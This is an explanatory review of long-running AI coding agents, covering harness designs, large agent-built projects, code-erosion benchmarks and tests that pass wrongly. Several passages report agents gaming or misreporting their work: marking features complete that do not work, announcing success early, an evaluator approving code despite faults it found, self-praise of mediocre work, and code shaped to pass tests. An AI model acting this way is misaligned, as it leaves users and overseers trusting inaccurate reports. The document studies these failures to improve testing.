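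Without explicit instructions on testing, Claude ran unit tests or sent requests directly to the server, then marked features as complete even though they didn't work for a user. Agents in FeatureLoop often made the same mistake. Anthropic then told Claude to test through a real browser, using a tool that clicks buttons and takes screenshots. It reports a dramatic improvement but gives no figures. The tool couldn't show the browser's built-in alert windows, and features that relied on them tended to have more bugs.

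### One cycle on an invoice program

Suppose an agent is building an invoice program in Python. An earlier session wrote this function, which adds up the lines of an invoice, and a test for it:

```python
def invoice_total(lines):
    return sum(price * quantity for price, quantity in lines)

def test_total():
    assert invoice_total([(100, 2), (50, 1)]) == 250
```

The next unfinished entry in the feature list is a discount:

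```json
{
  "description": "A percentage discount reduces the total",
  "steps": [
    "Create an invoice for one item at 100",
    "Enter a discount of 10%",
    "Check that the printed total is 90"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

The agent runs the existing test, which passes, and writes a new one:

```python
def test_discount():
    assert apply_discount(100, 10) == 90
```

This test fails at first because `apply_discount` doesn't exist. That failure is useful, since a test that passes before anyone has written the code isn't testing it. The agent then writes the function:

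```python
def apply_discount(price, percent):
    return price * percent / 100
```

The test fails again, with a more informative message:

```text
>       assert apply_discount(100, 10) == 90
E       assert 10.0 == 90
E        +  where 10.0 = apply_discount(100, 10)
```

The message names the new function and gives its input, its result and the expected value. The result, 10, is the discount itself, so the agent still has to subtract it from the price:

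```python
def apply_discount(price, percent):
    return price - price * percent / 100
```

Now `test_discount` passes, but the invoice doesn't use the discount yet. The agent connects the two:

```python
def invoice_total(lines, percent):
    subtotal = sum(price * quantity for price, quantity in lines)
    return apply_discount(subtotal, percent)
```

It then runs the full test suite, and `test_total`, which passed at the start of the session, fails:

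```text
TypeError: invoice_total() missing 1 required positional argument: 'percent'
```

This is a regression because invoices without a discount used to work, and the new version of `invoice_total` always requires a percentage. Only a few lines have changed since the test last passed, so the agent has little to search. It changes the first line to `def invoice_total(lines, percent=0):`, so the discount defaults to zero, and both tests pass.

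The agent still has to follow the steps in the feature list, because the repair has made another mistake possible. If the part of the program that reads the user's input never passes the percentage to `invoice_total`, the function uses zero without raising an error. Both tests would pass, but the customer would pay 100. The agent runs the program, enters an invoice with a 10% discount, and reads the printed total. If it is 90, the agent sets `passes` to true, saves the version as "Add percentage discount", and records the work in the progress file.

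The price of 100 is a poor choice for the test, though, because a function that subtracts 10 instead of 10% also returns 90. A second test with a price of 200 would catch this error, since the correct result is 180 and the faulty function returns 190.

### A planner, a builder and a tester

In the invoice example, the same agent writes the code and decides whether it works. Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own work even when it is plainly mediocre. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes a harness that divides the job among three agents.

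A planner agent expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. It leaves out detailed technical decisions because a mistake in them would spread to everything the other agents build. A generator agent then writes the code one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. Before each sprint, the generator and an evaluator agent agree on what counts as finished. For the sprint that built a game's level editor, they agreed on 27 criteria. Once the code is written, the evaluator uses the running application in a browser, as a user would, and checks the server and the database. If any grade falls below a set threshold, the sprint fails and the generator gets a detailed report.

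Rajasekaran tested the harness with a one-sentence request for a program that lets people design and play simple video games. Opus 4.5, working alone, took 20 minutes and cost $9. Its program looked right at first, but the game characters didn't respond to any input because the code connecting them to the running game was broken. Nothing on the screen showed where the fault was. The full harness took six hours and cost $200. The planner expanded the request into 16 features over ten sprints. Rajasekaran could play the resulting game, although his character sank into a platform and then reached a wall too high to jump over.

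The evaluator found faults that are easy to miss when reading code. For example, the server had one address for changing a single animation frame, which ended in the frame's number, and another for reordering the frames, which ended in the word `reorder`. Each definition was reasonable in itself, but the generator had put the single-frame address first, so the server tried to read `reorder` as a frame number and returned an error.

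The evaluator took several rounds of work to reach this standard. Early versions found real faults, then produced reasons to approve the code anyway. Rajasekaran read the logs for decisions he disagreed with and rewrote the prompt.

### What stronger models no longer needed

Some parts of the harness compensated for weaknesses that later models didn't have. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared what it took to be its context limit, so Anthropic's earlier harness cleared the context and started a new agent from written notes. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't wrap up early, so Rajasekaran let it work in one continuous session.

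With Opus 4.6, he removed the sprints as well. The generator built a whole application before the evaluator looked at it, then received a report and revised its work. The test project was a music production program that runs in a browser:

| Stage | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 min | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 h 7 min | $71.08 |
| First evaluation | 9 min | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 h 2 min | $36.89 |
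| Second evaluation | 7 min | $3.09 |
| Third build | 11 min | $5.88 |
| Third evaluation | 10 min | $4.06 |

The three evaluations made up about 8% of the $124.70 total cost that Rajasekaran reports. The first two found faults that might not show in a screenshot. In the first, users couldn't drag pieces of music along the timeline. In the second, the record button changed its appearance but captured no sound.

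So the small steps became unnecessary before the independent testing did. This fits the experiments with Python classes, in which tests helped much more than writing one method at a time. But Rajasekaran doesn't report a run of the music program with sprints, so we can't tell whether sprints would have improved it. He found the evaluator unnecessary for tasks that Opus 4.6 did reliably, but still useful for harder ones. He kept the planner because without it the generator built applications with fewer features.

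Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* also concludes that a harness contains assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these go out of date, though not all at once. A later Anthropic post, discussed in *A Harness for Every Run* (Balić, 2026), still listed laziness, an agent's bias towards its own work and drift from the goal as the ways long runs fail.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

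*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026, describes a much larger project. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Opus 4.6 write a C compiler in Rust without internet access. Each copy claimed a small task by creating a file named after it, did the work, merged it with the others' changes and deleted the file. The harness then started a new session for the next task.

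After nearly 2,000 sessions in two weeks, the compiler had 100,000 lines. The work cost just under $20,000, or about $10 a session and 20 cents a line. According to Carlini, the compiler could build version 6.9 of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor. It also passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. The failing tests served as a list of features, from which each agent could pick a different one. He kept the test output to a few lines to save context and put the details in a log file, with the word `ERROR` and the reason on the same line so that an agent could find them with a text search. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so he set up automatic checks on every change and enforced them more strictly. Regressions still remained frequent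 as the compiler approached the limit of what Opus could do.

The Linux kernel caused a different problem because compiling it is one huge task. All the agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's repairs. Carlini's software therefore compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC, an established C compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the new compiler had compiled its files correctly. If not, the software switched some of those files to GCC as well, until only a few remained that could be causing the failure. This resembles bisection, but it searches the files of one version instead of a series of versions. Each agent could now look for a different bug. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler compiled two particular files together, so the agents also had to search for faulty pairs.

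The compiler still had large gaps. It relied on GCC for a small part of the kernel's startup code on ordinary PCs. Its own assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were unreliable. Carlini also reports that the programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimisation switched off.

*CCC vs GCC* (2026), an independent test, used both compilers to build the database SQLite and ran the same 42 operations on each version. The new compiler's version gave correct results but took 2 hours and 6 minutes, about 737 times as long as the 10.3 seconds for the version GCC built without optimisation. A test that only compares results can't detect this slowdown. In the same trial, the new compiler translated all 2,844 C files of the Linux kernel without an error, but the linker could not combine them. Carlini reports a kernel that starts, so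 the two trials may have used different settings or versions.

The first example in the compiler's instructions, a program that prints a greeting, also failed on newly installed Fedora and Ubuntu systems, even though the compiler could pass a large test suite. The compiler didn't look in the right folders for two standard files.

Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM tools that many compilers depend on, reviewed the code in a post titled *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026). Willison (2026), in a post of the same title, quotes him comparing the result to a "competent textbook implementation", of the kind a strong team of undergraduates might build. Lattner also thought that several design choices were made to pass tests rather than to solve the general problem.

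### A browser that didn't always compile

Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in AI agents, tried using agents to build a web browser. In a January 2026 post, its chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works" after a week without human intervention. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, reports that the post had more than six million views.

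Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the project, began with one agent. He asked Opus 4.5 for a detailed plan and kept telling it to continue. It wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of its work and often announced success far too early. Lin then let many agents choose their own tasks through a shared file. They held on to the file for too long, so 20 agents did the work of two or three, and they avoided difficult tasks. In the design that worked, planner agents divided up the project and wrote no code, while each worker agent finished one task in its own copy of the files.

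Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents ran for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code in about 1,000 files. They used trillions of tokens, but Cursor gave no cost in dollars. About 2,000 agents were running at the peak, according to Willison's (2026) interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender*. The agents could consult the published web standards, compare screenshots with a reference image, and rely on Rust's strict compiler to reject many mistakes.

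In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin explains why he stopped requiring every saved version to work. When each change had to be fully correct, a single typing error could stop the whole system, because many agents abandoned their own tasks and got in one another's way trying to fix it. He accepted a small, steady rate of errors instead, and suggests having an agent regularly copy the project and repair the copy for release.

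On 16 January, an outside programmer who writes as embedding-shapes tried to compile the browser and got 34 errors. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, embedding-shapes (2026) also checked the last 100 saved versions and found none that compiled cleanly. Agents had merged changes while the automatic checks were failing. Bisection is of little use when the saved versions don't compile.

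Three days later, Cursor had added instructions for building the browser, and the programmer Simon Willison got it to run. In his post on *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) shows pages that are legible and mostly correct, with faults such as a huge plus sign beside Google's search button. The agents hadn't finished support for JavaScript, which most modern websites need, so it was switched off. Lin never intended the browser for everyday use. Lin found that the architecture of the first, simpler version could not be extended into a full browser, and blamed his initial instructions.

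### The method in two prompts

A small project doesn't need planners or a special harness. In July 2026, Willison wanted a simple coding agent of his own and gave Claude Fable 5 two instructions. He first asked for a written specification. He then asked the model to work by "red/green TDD" and to save a series of versions, making sure each time that the tests passed and the documentation was current (Willison, 2026, *llm-coding-agent 0.1a0*). Red/green means seeing a test fail before writing the code that makes it pass.

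The specification served as the feature list, and the series of saved versions replaced the separate sessions. Willison also told the agent to occasionally try the program by hand with a real language model connected. He generally recommends trying programs by hand because it often reveals problems that the automated tests missed. He called the result "pretty good for a first attempt" and published it as an early test version. It included a way to control the agent from other Python programs, which he hadn't asked for. He didn't build the same program in one go for comparison, so his example illustrates the method but doesn't measure its benefit.

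### What working this way costs

The published costs cover a wide range:

| Project | Model | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game maker, one agent | Opus 4.5 | 20 minutes | $9 |
| Game maker, full harness | Opus 4.5 | 6 hours | $200 |
| Music program | Opus 4.6 | 3 h 50 min | $125 |
| C compiler | Opus 4.6 | 2 weeks | just under $20,000 |
| Browser | GPT-5.2 and others | about a week | not published |

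These figures don't include the time people spent on prompts, tests and harnesses. Carlini thought that $20,000 was a fraction of what it would have cost him to write the compiler himself, but he had good test suites to start from.

Repeated testing can become expensive too. If each of $n$ features adds one test, and the agent runs the full suite after every feature, the number of test runs is

$$1 + 2 + \cdots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

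For 200 features, that makes 20,100 test runs, compared with 200 if the agent tests once at the end. Unit tests take a fraction of a second, so the extra runs hardly matter for a program like the invoice example. But if each test opens a browser and takes ten seconds, the runs take about 56 hours in total.

Anthropic's procedure limits testing time by starting each session with only a basic check of the application. Carlini gave his agents a fast option that runs a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent always got the same selection, so it could tell whether its own change had broken something, but the selection differed between agents. With a 10% selection, one agent has a 10% chance of running a particular test. If 16 agents have independent selections, the chance that at least one runs it is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or about 81%.

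### How far to trust the cases

Anthropic and Cursor sell coding agents, and they chose which projects to publish. Their engineers describe many failures, and outsiders have tested the compiler and the browser, but none of these projects was a controlled experiment. The only direct comparison is the game maker, which was built once with each method. The full harness had 22 times the budget, a much longer specification and a separate tester. A fairer comparison would give a single agent the same specification and another $191 to test and revise its work.

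The two largest projects are also better evidence about writing long programs than about writing new kinds of programs. C compilers and web browsers have detailed public standards, and the models' training data very likely includes the code of several. Carlini had ready-made test suites and GCC as a source of correct answers. Willison calls such test suites the "cheat code" for building a browser. A company that wants software for its own unusual pricing rules has neither a ready-made test suite nor an existing program to compare against, so somebody has to decide what each test should expect.

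All the harnesses were developed with models that newer ones have since surpassed. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the newer models, did no better on hard ProgramBench tasks when told to check everything. Someone starting a project with a current model can reasonably begin with a specification, tests and saved versions, and add separate agents only if the results aren't good enough.

### When one pass is enough

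Many programs don't need to be built this way. Once his coding agent was finished, Willison ran it with GPT-5.5 and asked in one sentence for a small program that shows the time in large characters made of text. The program worked. Anyone can check a clock by looking at it, and nobody will have to add features to this one.

Writing a program in one pass is reasonable when the program is short, resembles many existing ones, and produces a result the user can check directly. For the short Python problems in EsoLang-Bench, a feature list would only have added work. If a program written in one pass fails, the user can discard it and ask for another, but this stops being practical once other code depends on the program or it holds the user's data.

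A program that runs only once can still need a test. For example, a script that calculates this year's sales for a report may be deleted the same day, but the figure stays in the report. It's worth first running the script on three or four sales that the user has added up by hand.

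## Does the code get worse as features are added?

An agent can add features one at a time, pass every test after each one, and still make the program harder to change. A test checks what a program does but not how its code is organised, so the quickest way to pass a new test is often to add a special case to an existing function.

Suppose an online shop delivers to the UK and later adds France and Japan, each with a standard and an express charge. An agent that adds one country at a time might write this:

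```python
def delivery_charge(order):
    if order["country"] == "UK":
        if order["express"]:
            return 8
        return 4
    if order["country"] == "France":
        if order["express"]:
            return 14
        return 9
    if order["country"] == "Japan":
        if order["express"]:
            return 30
        return 20
```

It could also keep the charges in a table:

```python
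CHARGES = {"UK": (4, 8), "France": (9, 14), "Japan": (20, 30)}

def delivery_charge(order):
    standard, express = CHARGES[order["country"]]
    return express if order["express"] else standard
```

Both versions return the same charges for all three countries, so they pass the same tests. But every new country adds two branches to the first version and one table entry to the second. Adding same-day delivery to the first version would require a new branch in every country's block, and if the agent forgets Japan, a same-day order there gets the standard charge without an error.

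### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of decline using 36 problems with 196 checkpoints in total. At each checkpoint, the agent receives new requirements and must extend its earlier code. In one problem, it first builds a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints add other programming languages, searches by code structure, and automatic corrections. The requirements describe what the program should do but not how to organise it. Earlier versions of the benchmark had fewer problems, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

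None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. These tests include those from earlier checkpoints, so one mistake that is never fixed can make every later checkpoint fail. Without the earlier tests, GPT 5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints. It passed 66.8% when only the core tests were counted. Those cover behaviour that the requirements state or show directly, so many of its failures were in less obvious cases.

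The agents started a new conversation at each checkpoint and never saw the hidden tests or their results. The benchmark therefore shows what happens when agents build feature by feature without the reliable tests that the usual advice also calls for.

### Erosion and verbosity

Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that lies in its most complicated functions. Orlanski and colleagues give each function a weight, which they call its mass:

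$$\text{mass} = \text{cyclomatic complexity} \times \sqrt{\text{lines of code}}$$

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of branches plus one. Erosion is the share of the program's mass that is in functions with a complexity above 10.

If the shop delivers to five countries, the first version of `delivery_charge` has ten branches and 21 lines, so its mass is $11 \times \sqrt{21} \approx 50$. Suppose the rest of the program consists of four functions, each with a complexity of 2 and nine lines. Their combined mass is $4 \times 2 \times \sqrt{9} = 24$, so erosion is 50 divided by 74, or about 0.68. With four countries, the complexity of `delivery_charge` is only 9, so erosion is zero. Because the measure can jump when one function crosses the complexity limit, it is more useful as an average over many programs than as a score for a single program.

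Verbosity is the share of lines that are redundant. A line counts if it matches one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or belongs to a block that duplicates the structure of another. This function is verbose:

```python
def sort_names(names):
    if not names:
        return []
    result = sorted(names)
    return result
```

For any list, `return sorted(names)` does the same job, because Python already returns an empty list when it sorts one.

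Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Between the first checkpoint and the last, the average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. At first the function used a standard Python library to read the user's options. By the eighth checkpoint it read seven options with its own code, using two nearly identical branches for each, one for `--name value` and one for `--name=value`.

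### Comparison with human projects

Orlanski and colleagues calculated the same measures for 473 open-source Python projects, from hobby projects to major frameworks:

| | Agents | Human-maintained projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

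The growth rates are hard to compare because each step for the agents is a checkpoint that adds a whole feature, while each step for the human projects is a saved change that may be a one-line fix. The difference in average levels is firmer evidence, although the humans and agents also wrote different programs.

Stronger models seem to leave less eroded code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) ran SlopCodeBench with thirteen models that were current in October. Erosion correlated at −0.97 with the models' scores on DeepSWE, a benchmark of larger changes to existing projects. Three models scored below 20% on DeepSWE and the other ten above 50%, and a gap like that can produce a strong correlation by itself. The correlation also doesn't show whether erosion still grows as a stronger model adds features.

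### Sequences of real changes

*Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) presents SWE-STEPS, a benchmark that uses the history of existing projects instead of new programs. It contains sequences of 3 to 11 pull requests, which are sets of changes that a developer proposes to a project. The main experiment used 15 sequences with 80 pull requests in total. In one condition, the agent worked on each pull request in a clean copy of the human-written project. In another, it worked on them in order, building on its own earlier work. In a third, it received all the requirements at once. The agents got test results in all three conditions, with the same total number of rounds. The table shows the percentage of pull requests they completed.

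| Model | Each change on human code | One after another | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.3 | 43.8 | 45.0 |
| GPT 5.2 Chat | 56.3 | 48.8 | 37.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.8 | 43.8 | 38.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.3 | 31.3 | 27.5 |
| GPT 5.1 Codex Mini | 43.8 | 32.5 | 37.5 |

Every model did worse when it had to build on its own changes, and pass rates fell sharply as the sequences got longer. Agents did about as well with one request at a time as with everything at once, averaging 40% and 37% respectively. This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of small steps than the experiments with Python classes, because both conditions included test feedback. But the conditions still differed in other ways, since the agents given everything at once also made a plan first and usually cost more to run.

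Some of the decline is unrelated to code quality. Of Sonnet 4.5's 45 failures when it handled requests one after another, 20 occurred because it worked on an earlier request instead of the current one. For example, it was supposed to fix an error in how the pandas library reads nested data, but it saw old test output and rebuilt a feature from two requests before. The agents kept the whole sequence in one conversation, so starting a new session for each feature might prevent many of these mistakes.

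Shastry and colleagues also used SonarQube, which analyses code without running it, to measure cognitive complexity and technical debt. Cognitive complexity resembles cyclomatic complexity but gives nested branches extra weight. Technical debt is an estimate of the work needed to fix problems that make code hard to maintain. The agents tended to add more of both than the human developers did. In the Haystack project, Gemini 3 Pro completed all seven changes, but the technical debt in its code jumped towards the end, while the developers' version stayed near zero. In the Moto project, complexity often fell as the developers worked, perhaps because they reorganised old code. These comparisons cover only a few sequences from three projects.

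### Does poor structure cause later failures?

In SlopCodeBench, the share of checkpoints at which agents passed the core tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, and the cost of a checkpoint more than doubled. This may be because later checkpoints are harder, rather than because the code has eroded. Orlanski and colleagues found almost no correlation between erosion at one checkpoint and the pass rate at the next (−0.018). The number of lines of code was a better predictor (−0.212). Erosion correlated weakly with the cost of the next checkpoint (0.167), and the number of lines correlated more strongly (0.502).

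*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* tested ten agents using newer models on 280 chains of 20 requests in real Python projects, with a new conversation for each request and no feedback from the hidden tests. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, and its final code passed every test in 66.7% of chains. The average was 51%, and only 39% of chains had no mistake at any point. We would expect a similar share of mistake-free chains even if the code never became harder to work with, because an agent that completes 95% of single requests, as these did on average, would complete 20 in a row only 36% of the time.

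The researchers also gave agents the same requests on two versions of a project, one written by its human developers and one by the agent, after both had passed the hidden tests. Opus 5.5 completed 96.5% of requests on the human code and 95.9% on its own, and no model's success rate differed by more than four percentage points between the two versions. Undetected mistakes did much more harm. Requests failed about twice as often on code that already contained an undetected mistake, and Opus 5.5's success rate fell to 78.1% when at least three earlier requests had failed.

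So unnoticed mistakes clearly make later features harder to add, but the evidence that poor structure does so is weak. This result may not hold for a program that an agent has designed from the start, because all these chains began with human-written projects whose structure the agent could follow. The experiments also don't measure how much harder the code becomes for a person to read or change.

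### Asking for better code

The simplest remedy is to ask for cleaner code. Orlanski and colleagues tried two additional prompts with three models. The quality prompt listed wasteful and overcomplicated patterns to avoid, and the planning prompt told the model to write a plan before any code.

| Model | Erosion: plain, quality, planning | Checkpoints solved: plain, quality, planning |
|---|---|---|
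| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64, 0.42, 0.55 | 11.2%, 11.2%, 8.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51, 0.28, 0.39 | 10.7%, 9.2%, 9.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49, 0.21, 0.29 | 14.8%, 9.2%, 8.2% |

With the quality prompt, GPT 5.5's average erosion was lower than that of the human projects. But the prompts mostly improved the quality of the initial code. Quality still declined by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, and only GPT 5.4 with the quality prompt finished with better code than it started with.

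The prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint by about 12%, and the models usually solved fewer checkpoints. GPT 5.5 had the largest drop, from 14.8% to 8.2%, which is 13 of the 196 checkpoints. Part of that drop may be due to chance, because one early mistake can cause several later checkpoints to fail.

### A limit on complexity

The SlopCodeBench prompts gave the agent general instructions at the start of each checkpoint. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) instead sent the agent measurements as it worked. After each turn that changed the code, their software listed every changed function with a complexity above 6 and asked the agent to simplify it. A second kind of report listed changed lines that the agent's own tests didn't run. Other agents received the same general instructions after each change but no measurements, to separate the effect of the measurements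 from that of repeated reminders.

The researchers ran four newer models on 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems. With reminders alone, erosion at the final checkpoint ranged from 0.05 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 0.70 for GPT-6 Luna, so a recent model can still write badly eroded code. With complexity reports, erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint. The reports therefore kept erosion from building up, which the quality and planning prompts had mostly failed to do. For Haiku, most of the reduction came from the reminder, which lowered erosion by 0.38 before the agent saw any reports.

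An agent can also reduce erosion without simplifying anything. In the delivery program with five countries, it could move each country's charges into a separate function. The complexity of `delivery_charge` would drop from 11 to 6, but the program would still have ten branches. To measure this effect, Chapados and colleagues moved the code of functions used only once back to where the program called them. For three of the models, only 8 to 18% of the difference in erosion remained, so most of the improvement came from splitting functions. The total number of branches in these models' programs did fall by 14 to 21%, so part of the code was simpler. Shorter functions are also easier to test.

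The cleaner code didn't work better. When agents received both kinds of report, the share of hidden tests they passed fell by an average of 1.7 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 0.1. Counting runs with missing results as failures made the loss 4.0 points, which was statistically significant. Chapados and colleagues expect simpler code to help in much larger programs, but they haven't tested this.

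When agents received reports about untested lines but not about complexity, erosion rose for three of the four models. Pushing an agent to test more of its code doesn't improve the code's structure and may make it slightly worse.

### Review, repeated attempts and refactoring

Another remedy is to have a model review the code and revise it. This takes extra calls to the model, which an agent could instead use to write several versions and keep the best. Most studies of quality techniques don't compare them with this alternative. After reviewing 628 such studies, Kadam tested ten techniques with equal numbers of calls. In the baseline method, called best-of-n, the model wrote several solutions, software discarded those that failed the example tests, and code analysers picked the one with the fewest problems.

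The table shows results for Claude Opus 5.5. Each method except the single attempt used up to four calls, or four complete agent runs for DeepSWE.

| Method | Problems per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity | Readability (1–5) | DeepSWE tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 21.4 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 75.2% |
| Quality instruction | 20.0 | 7.5 | 4.4 | 71.8% |
| Review by the same model | 20.5 | 7.5 | 4.3 | 68.5% |
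| Separate reviewer | 17.8 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 76.6% |
| Correction of analyser warnings | 7.8 | 7.8 | 4.5 | 66.2% |
| Best of four | 15.3 | 7.3 | 4.7 | 71.9% |

Fixing the analysers' warnings removed most of the problems those tools could detect. But the code was more complex than the best of four attempts and scored lower for readability, and the agent solved fewer DeepSWE tasks than in a single attempt. Using a separate reviewer gave the best results for complexity and DeepSWE, though its lead over best-of-four was within the margin of error on both. Opus 5.5 scored the readability of its own code, but a second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, broadly agreed with its ratings.

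In a single call, the quality instruction raised the number of problems by 4 to 7 per 1,000 lines on all four models that Kadam tested in depth. Similar prompts had reduced erosion on SlopCodeBench, perhaps because a growing program leaves more decisions about structure to the agent. In a comparison of 66 published techniques on one model, only one beat best-of-n by more than the margin of error, about as many as would be expected by chance.

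The effect of a prompt may also depend on how the program is organised. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) compared two program designs on eleven measures of structure. Different prompts changed the structure of only one design, while an AI reviewer changed both. These changes were not necessarily improvements.

Programmers traditionally deal with this problem by refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, such as replacing the branches in `delivery_charge` with a table. None of Kadam's ten techniques was a separate refactoring step after each feature, and most of the tests used short programs that didn't grow. The complexity reports come closest to such a step, because on SlopCodeBench agents went back and edited 87 to 94% of the functions listed in the reports. So far, there is more evidence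 that agents will reorganise code when software flags it than that doing so helps with later features.

Refactoring also depends on good tests. If a customer in Brazil places an order, the first version of `delivery_charge` returns `None`, while the table version stops with an error. Suppose another part of the shop's code uses that `None` to display "We don't deliver to your country". Switching to the table would break the message, but tests that cover only the UK, France and Japan would still pass.

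## When do passing tests mislead?

A test is useful only if it fails when the program is wrong. Suppose a car park charges $3 for each hour or part of an hour, with a maximum of $20. An 80-minute stay counts as two hours, so it should cost $6. In each row of this table the program is wrong, but its only test passes:

| Problem | What the test checks | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| The test is wrong | 80 minutes cost $3 | Rounds to the nearest hour and charges $3 |
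| The test is too weak | 80 minutes cost more than nothing | Rounds to the nearest hour and charges $3 |
| Important behaviour has no test | 80 minutes cost $6 | Charges $6 but has no maximum, so ten hours cost $30 |
| The program passes the test without doing the task | 80 minutes cost $6 | Charges $6 for every stay |

All four are silent failures, and the passing test makes it less likely that anyone will look for them.

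### One misreading in both the code and the test

An agent that builds feature by feature usually writes the code and the test from the same sentence in the requirements. If it takes "each hour or part of an hour" to mean the nearest hour, it might write this:

```python
def parking_fee(minutes):
    return 3 * round(minutes / 60)

def test_parking_fee():
    assert parking_fee(80) == 3
```

The function divides 80 by 60, rounds 1.33 to 1 and returns 3. The agent worked out the expected answer from the same misreading, so the test passes. Writing the test first wouldn't help, because the agent had already misread the requirement. The test could still catch a slip in the formula, since the agent is unlikely to make the same slip when it works out the expected answer.

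Faulty code can also mislead an agent that writes its tests after the code. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, asked eleven models to write tests for 318 Java methods with real bugs. They call a test misguided if it passes on the buggy version of a method and fails on the repaired one. Models produced significantly more misguided tests from buggy code than from repaired code, and fewer tests that exposed the bug. For example, one method should return true for two pieces of text with the same characters, even if Java stores them in different kinds of object. The buggy version returned false for two copies of "abc" stored in different ways, and a model shown this code wrote a test that required false.

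To remedy this, the researchers have the model describe what the method should do, then write the tests from that description without seeing the code. Adding the description but leaving the buggy code in view didn't help much. This supports writing tests first, when there is no faulty code to copy.

### Checking tests and code against each other

If nobody can check every test by hand, software can compare many tests with many programs and look for agreement. *MineValiCoder* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. The paper gives the example of a function that should square a number and a wrong test that expects 6 for the input 4. An agent that trusts the test might change `return x * x` to `return x + 2`, which passes.

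MineValiCoder has a model write eight sets of tests from the problem description. It then hides each expected output, asks the model to work it out again, and keeps the test only if the two answers match. The researchers ran the tests on programs known to be correct and found that this filtering raised the share of valid tests from 80.7% to 93.3% on HumanEval, from 82.6% to 87.3% on MBPP, and from 72.9% to 84.1% on APPS, which includes competition problems.

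The system next develops eight programs, each with a different set of tests. It accepts a repair only if the program passes the test it had failed and every test it passed before. If the set also includes correct tests for 0 and 3, the system rejects `x + 2`, which returns 2 and 5 instead of 0 and 9. After several failed repairs, it stops trying to pass that test. The rule still allows some bad repairs, such as a program that returns 6 for the input 4 and the correct square for every other input.

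To choose among the finished programs, the system runs them all on the tests from every set and gives both programs and tests a score. In simplified form, each round of scoring follows two rules:

$$\text{program's new score} = \text{sum of the scores of the tests it passes}$$

$$\text{test's new score} = \text{sum of the scores of the programs that pass it}$$

The full version also blends each new score with the previous one and rescales the results. Suppose two programs return `x * x`, a third returns `x * (x + 1)`, and the last test in the table is wrong. Every program and test starts with a score of 1.

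| Test | Both `x * x` programs | `x * (x + 1)` | Test's score after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 gives 0 | pass | pass | 8 |
| 3 gives 9 | pass | fail | 6 |
| 4 gives 16 | pass | fail | 6 |
| 2 gives 6 | fail | pass | 2 |

The correct programs now score 7 each and the wrong one scores 4. The system also discards any program that fails a test with a higher score than one it passes. The third program fails the test for 3, which scores 6, but passes the test for 2, which scores 2, so the system discards it.

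Zhao and colleagues compared MineValiCoder with a single attempt and with CodeT, an older system that also generates several programs and tests and selects a program by agreement. The table shows the share of problems that GPT-4 solved:

| Benchmark | Single attempt | CodeT | MineValiCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 80.1% | 92.1% | 96.3% |
| MBPP | 81.1% | 86.5% | 87.4% |
| APPS | 30.7% | 45.3% | 64.0% |
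| LiveCodeBench | 38.7% | 41.3% | 51.3% |

On HumanEval and MBPP, these scores are within a point of those reported for PyCapsule, a system that used the benchmarks' own correct tests. Without the first stage, which produces and filters the tests, MineValiCoder's HumanEval score was 90.9%. But all the problems are short, and the other models in the experiment have only 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the gains may differ for current models on whole programs.

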